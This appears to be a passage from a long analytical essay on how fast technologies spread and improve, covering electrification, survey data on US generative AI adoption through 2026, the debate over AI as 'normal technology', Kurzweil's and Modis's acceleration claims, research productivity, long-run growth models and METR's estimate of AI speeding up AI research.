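The best evidence for this reply comes from countries that electrified after the United States. Japanese cotton mills were using electric motors by 1903, and by 1930 Japanese industry, using borrowed technology, had gone further than American industry in switching to electric power. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories had caught up with American ones by the end of the decade. David and Wright explain that such followers didn't have to repeat the pioneer's mistakes.

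But these countries inherited experience with the same technology, and a manager who knows how to lay out an electric factory doesn't necessarily know how to reorganise an office around computers. Faster adoption didn't guarantee equal gains either. British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year in 1924–37, far below the American rate in the 1920s. Comparing electricity with computers tests the reply more directly, and the result counts against it. American firms had far more infrastructure and management experience at the start in 1971 than in 1894, yet the productivity surge took just as long to arrive.

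One possible reason is that firms also inherit things that slow them down. AT&T had organised its whole business around telephone operators, which delayed mechanical switching for decades. New firms have less to undo. Devine notes that electricity companies found it easier to sell to manufacturers building new plants than to those who already generated their own power. Jovanovic and Rousseau likewise find that newly listed companies made an unusually large share of investment while electricity, and later computers, were spreading.

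Another reply to Crawford is that AI might eventually do much of the redesigning itself. People had to work out how to use steam engines, electric motors and the computers of the 1990s, so we can't estimate from their history how much time this would save.

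## Generative AI as the newest case

Generative AI took about five years to reach the public. It then spread to most countries in a few days, and within four years most working-age Americans were using it. Work has changed more slowly. In late 2025, fewer than a third of Americans who used generative AI for their jobs used it every day, and there is little sign yet that firms have reorganised around it as factories did around electric motors.

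### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Today's chatbots rely on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers, then adjusts the list according to the other words in the passage, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". After many rounds of adjustment, the model predicts what comes next. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) credits this design with making open-ended answers possible.

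OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about five years after the invention of the transformer. But it had charged developers for access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020, so the gestation lag was strictly about three years. Both figures are short compared with the 5 to 13 years that Gross and colleagues found for consumer products invented since 1964. The lag would be more than fifty years if counted from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, but ELIZA followed hand-written rules, whereas ChatGPT learned from text. ChatGPT reached other countries with almost no lag, by WIPO's count of first users.

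### Growth among American adults

Since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about generative AI every quarter in the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They count anyone who uses generative AI for any purpose, however rarely, as an adopter. In FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, the series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* gives an adoption rate of 44.6% for the third quarter of 2024, 54.5% a year later and 61.8% for the second quarter of 2026.

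If the ceiling is 100%, then

k = [ln(0.618/0.382) − ln(0.446/0.554)] / 1.75 ≈ 0.40 per year

and the growth duration, 4.39/k, is about 11 years. That matches television and is about twice as fast as the internet. With a ceiling of 80%, it would be about 8 years.

However, a single logistic curve doesn't fit the whole history. Extending this one backwards would put use at 10% in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so use must have grown much faster in the first two years than it has since. It probably passed 10% between ChatGPT's release and August 2024, and at the recent pace it would pass 90% in late 2030. The growth duration would then be six to eight years, shorter than for any of the American household technologies compared earlier. This assumes that the remaining non-users are no harder to win over than the logistic curve implies, but dishwashers stalled well before 90%.

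The fast start doesn't continue an older trend. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) fitted trends to the well-known chart of technology adoption in American households. The time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000, but the time to reach 10% didn't fall. Those trends, extrapolated to 2022, imply about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 12 to reach half. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT's weekly users reached a number equal to 10% of the US population in just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

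The fall in the time to reach 70% is uncertain. Epoch AI kept only technologies that had reached 70% by 2005, when its data ended. This right truncation excludes recent technologies that spread slowly. The estimate for ChatGPT is also rough, because it assumes that Americans' share of users equals their share of visits to the website.

### Any use, daily use and hours of use

In the first results from the Real-Time Population Survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that by late 2024 generative AI had spread as fast as the personal computer at work, and faster than either the personal computer or the internet overall, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. But a personal computer was expensive and ChatGPT had a free version, so people could start using generative AI with much less commitment.

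Use grows more slowly under more demanding definitions. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports three measures of use at work from the same survey. The table adds the growth duration that one year's change implies if every worker eventually adopts, and the year when use would reach half of workers.

| Use at work | November 2024 | November 2025 | Growth duration (years) | Half of workers |
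|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 31% | 41% | 10 | 2026 |
| At least once in the past week | 26% | 35% | 10 | 2027 |
| Every day in the past week | 9% | 12% | 14 | 2032 |

The choice between any use and daily use moves the halfway date by about six years. One year of survey data is a weak basis for a date in 2032, but data from the first months after November 2025 fit the weekly curve. The curve predicts about 40% for the second quarter of 2026, and a tracker page by the writer Dror Poleg puts the actual figure at nearly 40%.

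Gallup's surveys suggest that frequent use of AI at work has recently grown faster. In February 2026, Gallup asked 23,717 US employees about AI of any kind. Half used it in their jobs and 28% used it frequently, meaning at least a few times a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Epoch AI gives Gallup's earlier figures for frequent use as 11% in 2023 and 19% in June 2025. Frequent use therefore rose by 8 percentage points in about two years and then by 9 in about eight months.

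Hours are a better measure of how intensively people use AI, though they depend on people's own estimates. In late 2024, workers used generative AI during 1 to 5% of all working hours, according to Bick and colleagues. The share has risen since, as FRED Blog reported in August 2026. In life, physical and social science occupations, it rose from 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10.1% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. That series is erratic and stood at 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

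Workers' estimates of the time they save have also risen. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the saving at 1.6% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later. Averaged over users and non-users, 2.2% is about 50 minutes of a 40-hour week.

These averages are small even though AI use is spread across most occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations. The share reaches half in only 40% of occupations, and for fewer than 3% of job tasks. The underlying study of the same title, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), calls this pattern "widespread but shallow". People doing very similar work differ so much in their use of AI that a forecaster can't infer adoption from the tasks AI can do.

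### Why estimates for firms run from 25% to 90%

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn from a sample of 1.2 million. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms saying they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%, a larger increase than in the previous two years.

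Under the broader question, AI use rose from 17.3% of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. This implies a growth duration of about nine years, and at that pace 90% of firms would use AI by about 2033. Many small firms may never need it, so use could level off at a much lower share.

The question changed again in October. An executive order had led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name has had no obvious effect.

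Short-term movements in this survey have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart in which AI use by large firms seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. When Willison updated the chart a year later, use by firms with at least 250 employees had risen, under the broader question, from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

Other sources give much higher figures. Ramp, a business payments company, checks whether its customers paid for an AI product each month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's result as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only Ramp's customers, who may be unusually keen on new technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives and gives more weight to firms with more employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero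 and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in four countries. The consulting firm McKinsey surveys people at organisations around the world. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), describes who was surveyed.

| Survey | Who was asked | What counted as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms with employees, each counted equally | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25% |
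| Ramp | More than 85,000 US businesses, through payment records | Any payment for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US executives, weighted by employment | Firm has adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Regular use in at least one business function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

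Firm size explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census survey's figure (18%) and the Atlanta survey's (78%), although Allen attributes much of the gap to it. Large firms are more likely to use AI, and they employ most workers but make up a tiny share of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting the Census answers by employment, instead of counting each firm equally, raises the figure from 18% to 32%. Most of the gap must therefore come from who answers and how they interpret the question. Executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI, and some Census respondents may think the question is about more substantial use.

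Firms' own plans have predicted AI use fairly well over short periods. In the winter of 2025–26, according to Bonney and colleagues, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the actual share between mid-May and late July was 20.6 to 21.8%. The plans firms reported by early May were slightly too low. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the highest expected share at 23%, and six months later the actual share was 25%.

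### The argument for decades

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* summarises the four steps in their account: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws then adapt.

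Each step has its own speed limit, according to Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology*. A model that passes a bar exam may still be too unreliable for a law firm to use. People need time to learn what a product is good for, and organisations and laws usually change more slowly than people do. Progress at one step can also depend on a later one. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed two decades because they had to test each improvement on real roads before attempting the next.

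This argument is consistent with rapid advances in AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. It also predicts that the world in 2027 will look much like the world in 2025, which people can soon check.

The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from 2025. The group expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that AI is unusually easy to adopt because people can consult it as they would an assistant.

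### Easy access and slow habits

People can use generative AI on devices they already own, so new versions can spread quickly. Epoch AI found that customers paying for Anthropic's models through the online service OpenRouter switched almost entirely to each new model within two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making a product available to people is only the first part of diffusion. They criticise a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Netflix or Spotify. Unlike ChatGPT, Netflix required a subscription and Spotify was at first invitation-only. They also note that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million, and suggest that it had run out of curious early users.

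That slowdown didn't last. Epoch AI cites reports that ChatGPT's users rose from 110 million in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025. The two series may count users differently, but a fourfold increase in 15 months suggests that ChatGPT had not yet reached most of the people interested in it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better example in the slow uptake of "thinking" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, because ChatGPT began choosing the model for the user. Users no longer had to learn when to choose a thinking model, which might have taken them years. Companies can't remove the need for learning in every case, but forecasters should separate skills that users must acquire from choices that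 software can make for them.

### High-stakes work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex systems are harder to check before use. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

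AI Futures Project answers that these examples come from the most cautious institutions and an older kind of AI. Doctors can consult a chatbot without waiting for their hospital to buy anything. The group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but it covered only doctors who already used such models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

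By 2026, regulated industries were using AI at least as much as others overall. In the Census survey to 4 October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all firms. In finance, the share was about 30% at the end of 2025, well above the average. Regulation therefore does not necessarily keep a whole industry from adopting AI.

Adoption figures don't show that AI is making an industry's riskiest decisions, because a clinic counts as a user whether it uses AI to write advertisements or to diagnose patients. A forecaster interested in diagnosis needs data on that task rather than on how quickly clinics adopt note-taking software.

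### Can AI do the reorganising?

Even if every worker used AI, firms might gain little without changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the tasks AI speeds up are often not the ones holding a business back. A lawyer who drafts faster still has to wait for the court, and an opponent with the same software can file more documents too.

*Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will instead adapt itself to existing jobs, so firms won't have to redesign them. The best evidence for this comes from software development. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that about a fifth of organisations in the McKinsey survey of May and June 2026 were expanding their use of coding agents. Nearly a third had decided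 not to buy some software because they could build it themselves with such tools.

Building software used to be a large part of the cost of reorganising a firm around computers, so cheaper software should shorten the process. But firms still have other work to do, such as deciding who is responsible for a result and persuading staff to give up familiar routines.

The share of organisations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. If AI were already doing most of the reorganising, small organisations should have benefited especially, since they have fewer specialists to do it. They may simply have fewer processes worth automating, but their lack of progress suggests that agents still need considerable help to fit into a business. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker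 John Deere, much as Detroit's electricity company once sent engineers to install motors.

Most firms that use AI do so in only a few business functions, which also suggests that reorganisation is at an early stage. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI had introduced it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it to help with tasks that people still did, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it.

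### The firms that adopt first

AI Futures Project expects the companies that build AI to adopt it first, along with governments and armed forces, so its forecast doesn't depend on most firms adopting AI quickly. AI developers know how to use their own models, face little regulation and can try a new model before anyone else. If AI speeds up their research, they could produce much more capable systems while most other firms are still experimenting. The group concedes that factories face greater barriers, because they may need robots and new equipment.

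The firm surveys can't refute this argument, because a handful of AI developers has almost no effect on a national average. But they do show that adoption is very uneven. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of all US firms used AI, compared with 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

*Lab vs. Life* also argues that bold adopters may take business from cautious ones, so the economy can change before most existing firms do. Consistent with this, Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger and more productive firms, and Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly performed better. But successful firms may adopt AI because they have the money and skilled staff to try it, so neither result shows that AI made them successful.

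Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project are therefore partly forecasting different things. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with when most organisations will have changed, and the AI Futures Project with when a few will have become far more capable. They disagree directly about whether those few could then overcome the obstacles facing everyone else. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligent AI could overcome them, for example by helping to change regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor think better technical design can't remove external obstacles, but admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

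### Productivity so far

Experiments have found large gains on particular tasks. Baily and colleagues cite one in which call-centre staff became 14% more productive with an AI assistant. If workers used AI for 5% of their hours and gained 14% in those hours, total output would rise by only

0.05 × 14% = 0.7%

At the same gain per hour, workers would have to use AI for about 70% of their hours to raise output by 10%. Current models are far more capable than those in the early experiments, so the gain per hour is probably larger now. Even so, the total gain is limited because many workers use AI for only a small share of their hours.

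The survey of time savings gives another estimate. If workers turned all the time they saved into extra output, the rise in savings from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours would have increased output per hour by

(1 − 0.016) / (1 − 0.022) − 1 ≈ 0.6%

in the year to early 2026. That would be a substantial contribution, close to the 0.6 percentage points a year that Crafts attributes to electricity in 1899–1929. But workers may overestimate what they save or spend the time on other things. The estimate also leaves out any improvement in the quality of their work.

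Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than 0.5% a year. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but that its effects aren't clear in aggregate data. Tabarrok reports that in the Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees in the previous six months. Firms that reported a change were split almost evenly between increases and cuts.

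This is weak evidence for either side, because ChatGPT came out only four years ago. Productivity in American factories surged about 25 years after electricity reached 1% of use in the median industry, and the surge from computers took about as long. If generative AI reached a similar point around 2023, the same delay would put its surge in the late 2040s. A surge by the early 2030s would be strong evidence of faster reorganisation if it were led by firms that use AI rather than those that build data centres and chips.

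## Whether faster adoption means faster technological change

How fast inventions appear, how fast each one improves and how fast each one spreads are separate rates, and evidence that one has risen is not evidence that the others have. From 1950 to 1975, the time new semiconductor devices took to reach Britain didn't shorten, yet chips became tens of thousands of times more complex. Iowa's farmers switched to hybrid corn in about five years, but yields took decades to reach their present level.

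### What a shorter lag adds to growth

Faster spread does speed up technological change, but only while the spread is still getting faster. Call the best technology in existence the frontier, and suppose that it improves at a steady rate g. If people use what was at the frontier L years ago, then in year t

technology in use = e^(g × (t − L))

and its growth rate is the rate of change of the exponent:

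growth in use = g × (1 − dL/dt)

Here dL/dt is the yearly change in the lag, which is negative when the lag is shrinking. If the lag falls evenly from 40 years to 10 over a century, dL/dt is −0.3 and growth in use is 1.3g. Users get 130 years of frontier progress in that century, 100 from the frontier's advance and 30 from the shorter lag. The table assumes that g is 2% a year.

| What happens to the lag | dL/dt | Growth in use |
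|---|---|---|
| Stays at 40 years | 0 | 2.0% |
| Falls from 40 to 10 over a century | −0.3 | 2.6% |
| Stays at 10 years | 0 | 2.0% |
| Falls from 10 to 0 over 20 years | −0.5 | 3.0% |
| Stays at 0 | 0 | 2.0% |

A society with a constant adoption lag of 10 years grows no faster than one with a constant lag of 40. If technology improves 2% a year, the 30-year lead makes the first society's technology about 1.8 times as good, but it gains this advantage only once. Removing the remaining 10 years would add another 22%, which is the most that faster adoption could still add.

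Countries have probably already had most of this gain. On the trend that Fink and colleagues fitted to adoption lags, inventions from 1876 reached the average country in about 1918, and those from 1983 in about 1996. Inventions made over 107 years therefore arrived within 78 years, or 1.4 times as fast as people made them. The same trend puts the lag for a 2009 invention below ten years, so the lag can shrink by less than ten more years.

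One objection is that g may depend on the lag. Suppose that each generation of a technology takes 10 years to develop, and that nobody can start on it until the previous generation is in general use. With a lag of 40 years, a new generation appears every 50 years. Cutting the lag to 10 years reduces that interval to 20, so progress is 2.5 times as fast for as long as the lag stays short. Few technologies are this constrained. Texas Instruments was making silicon transistors in 1954, when few products contained even the older germanium ones. But chip makers needed sales of one generation to pay for the next, so some of this effect is real, and Kurzweil's theory depends on it.

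### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, so each stage takes less time. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, so the acceleration itself speeds up. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but he expects a new one to replace it, a change he calls a paradigm shift.

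His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the calculating speed per $1,000 of 49 machines built during the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote in 2001. This is strong evidence that one technology improved faster and faster, but the data don't measure how often new technologies appear or how quickly they spread.

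Kurzweil goes much further, claiming that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. He calculated that the twenty-first century would therefore produce about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate reached by its end, since a rate that rises continuously, doubling every decade, gives about 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's own account of history also limits how long the time for a paradigm shift can have been halving every decade. He says that a paradigm shift took a century or two in AD 1000 and only a few years by 2001. Going from 150 years to 3 takes between five and six halvings, an average of one every 180 years or so. If they came every decade, they would all fit into the last sixty years of the millennium, with no acceleration in the 940 years before. If the halvings themselves came faster over time, as Kurzweil holds,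 the rate of one per decade describes only a brief recent period, which is a weak basis for forecasting a whole century.

### Why lists of milestones crowd towards the present

Kurzweil argues for a much longer trend with a chart called *Countdown to Singularity*. For each major event since life began, it plots how long ago the event happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a tenfold change. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between events shrinks towards the present.

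Part of this slope is unavoidable, because the gap between one past event and the next can't be longer than the time since the first. An event from 10 years ago, for example, can't be followed by a gap of more than 10 years. The rest could come from how people choose events. Suppose a historian picks milestones from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, because recent events are better documented and seem more important. The gaps are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which fall on a straight line. A historian with the same habits in AD 1000 would have drawn the same line, with change appearing to speed up towards AD 1000.

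List-makers also tend to divide recent history more finely. Our World in Data's timeline lists agriculture as one invention, though people developed it over thousands of years through many separate discoveries. The telegraph, telephone, radio, internet and smartphone each have their own entry. The timeline also gives each year since 1800 far more space than earlier years. This makes the chart readable, since an even scale would squeeze almost everything into the right-hand corner, but it also leaves more room for recent inventions.

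The physicist Theodore Modis faced this criticism when he analysed 20 milestones that he had chosen with colleagues. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he therefore collected 13 lists from sources including Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He grouped their 302 dates into 28 milestones. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) likewise compared 15 lists and found the same crowding in all of them.

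Using several lists reduces the effect of any one person's taste, but it can't remove a bias that all the list-makers share, and all of them were looking back from the late twentieth century. The lists are also least independent for the twentieth century, the period that matters most for forecasting. Only two of Modis's 13 lists covered it, Sagan's and his own, and Modis considered Sagan's dates distorted because Sagan had fitted them into a one-year calendar.

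*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* points out that the researcher Panov's curve is a mirror image of Kurzweil's, because Panov plotted the number of shifts per year, which is one divided by the gap between them. Their agreement is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one author's choices, but both were looking back from the present.

Some of the acceleration must be real, since people made stone tools for more than two million years before they controlled fire, and no plausible bias could hide an industrial revolution in prehistory. The acceleration over the last century or two is doubtful. One could test it by comparing lists written at different times. If the entries in lists from 1900 cluster near 1900, and later writers dropped most of the nineteenth-century entries, then much of the clustering comes from writers favouring recent events.

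#### Modis's forecasts

Modis treated a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all milestones were equally important, so the complexity each one added was inversely proportional to the time until the next. A chart of his "complexity" is therefore based only on the gaps between milestones and provides no separate evidence that the world became more complex.

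He then fitted two curves. In one, each gap was less than half as long as the one before. The other was logistic, with gaps that reached a minimum and then lengthened. The first predicted further gaps of 13, 6 and 3 years, and the second predicted 38, 45 and 69. The logistic curve fitted better, but not by enough to decide between them.

About twenty years later, Modis reported in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the first curve had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The remaining gaps on that curve add up to less than three years, so it also implied infinitely many milestones by about 2020. That forecast failed, which counts against extending the straight line on Kurzweil's chart. The failure doesn't refute his halving every decade, because that never reaches zero.

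The logistic curve has not done especially well either. It put the next milestone in about 2033, but *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. Modis now expects the next one in about 2050–2052. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) still argues that the acceleration may soon ease. Neither curve has had a fair test, because Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone.

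### How fast individual technologies improve

The mechanical engineer John Lienhard measured how quickly technologies improved instead of relying on lists of milestones. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard 1979) compares 14 examples, each with a measure of quality that engineers had been trying to raise. He left out measures of size, such as the height of buildings. For each example he calculated a time constant, the number of years quality takes to rise by a factor of e (about 2.7). The table shows eight of the examples.

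| Technology | Measure of quality | Period | Time constant (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 45 |
| Steam power | Fuel efficiency | 1742–1850 | 33 |
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 49 |
| Refrigeration | Closeness to absolute zero | 1860–1936 | 10 |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 13 |
| Radio | Broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 3 |
| Computers | Bits divided by time per addition | 1945–70 | 1.1 |
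| Integrated circuits | Components per circuit | 1959–76 | 1.4 |

Lienhard found that the time constant stayed around 40 years for technologies that began before the 1830s, so quality roughly doubled during an engineer's working life. For later technologies, the time constant halved about every 25 years. He links the change to the rise of professional engineers and research laboratories, and argues that people who saw technology improving quickly began to demand faster improvement.

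He also found that an established technology kept improving at its original rate. The speed of land transport rose at the same pace before and after the 1830s, even after aircraft overtook trains and cars. If this is right, a forecaster should judge an existing technology by its own record and apply the general acceleration only to new ones.

There are several reasons to be cautious. Only four of the 14 examples began before 1832, too few to show that the rate had been constant for centuries. The choice of measure can also decide the result. Lienhard measured refrigeration by the inverse of the temperature, which grows without limit near absolute zero. In 1860 the best machine reached 65 degrees below room temperature, and by the 1930s researchers had come within a hundredth of a degree of absolute zero, 298 degrees below. Counted in degrees, that is only a 4.6-fold improvement in 76 years,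 so

time constant = 76 / ln(4.6) ≈ 50 years

which is as slow as anything in the table. Lienhard had good physical reasons for his choice, but many new technologies offer a similar choice of measures.

Integrated circuits did not keep improving at their original rate. A time constant of 1.4 years means that the number of components doubled every year, and Moore later changed his prediction to a doubling every two years. Many of Lienhard's newest examples covered only a technology's first few decades. If other technologies slow down in the same way, the acceleration he found comes partly from comparing young technologies with old ones.

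### More researchers for the same progress

Even a steady rate of improvement can take more and more work. In a reader's comment on Econlib (2005) about Kurzweil's predictions, the economist Barkley Rosser argued that if research has diminishing returns, the number of innovations could double without productivity growing any faster.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured these returns in 2020, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They started from a simple identity:

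growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep it growing at that rate. Research productivity in semiconductors had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Over 43 years, that is a decline of

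ln(18) / 43 ≈ 6.7% a year

so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years just to keep up the same pace. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. Research effort rose 23-fold, yet productivity growth roughly halved.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. A 35% increase added vastly more transistors to a chip in 2014 than in 1971, even per researcher. Percentages are the right choice for forecasting whether exponential growth will continue, but they are less suitable for judging whether researchers have become worse at their jobs.

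Kurzweil's law allows for this, since he expects spending on a successful technology to rise. But that growth has limits, because a country can raise the share of its workers who do research for a long time, but not past 100%. Unless something other than people can do the research, falling research productivity will eventually slow the frontier's advance. Faster adoption can offset that slowdown only until the adoption lag reaches zero.

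### Growth over thousands of years

World output reflects all three speeds as well as population growth, and economists have used it to look for acceleration over a much longer period. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* that the world economy has grown at three distinct rates. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 900 years under farming and every 6 years in the industrial era. Each growth rate was more than a hundred times the previous one. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to days or weeks, and Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that such a jump might happen within a century.

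In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman instead treated history as one continuous acceleration. More output supports more people and investment, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. In the simplest version of his model, with Y for world output,

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

where s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is 0.5, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman added random shocks, fitted the model to estimates going back to 10,000 BC, and got a median date of 2047. He didn't take this as a literal prediction, since output can't be infinite. He read it as a sign that steady growth may be less stable than it looks.

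The two models disagree about the present. In Hanson's model, growth is steady within each era, and a forecaster should watch for the start of a new one. In Roodman's model, growth should have been speeding up all along, but the world economy has grown more slowly in recent decades than the model predicts. The main reason is probably that as families grew richer, they began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to faster population growth.

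The early data can't settle the disagreement, because researchers estimated most prehistoric output from rough guesses about population and the assumption that people lived near subsistence. Hanson's pattern contains only two jumps, which is a weak basis for predicting a third. In both models, a new source of research labour could raise growth a great deal, and AI is the obvious candidate.

### AI speeding up AI research

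The best evidence that AI has begun to do this comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

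The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to the tests.

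METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. If it has risen to only 1.4 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

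AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If each used to contribute half of the progress and the growth of computing power hasn't changed, then algorithms must now improve x times as fast, where

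0.5 + 0.5x = 2, so x = 3

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, tripling the pace takes 9 times (3²) as much labour. Cotra estimates that it would take 4 to 9 times as much, rising to perhaps 10 because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra considers these figures very uncertain.

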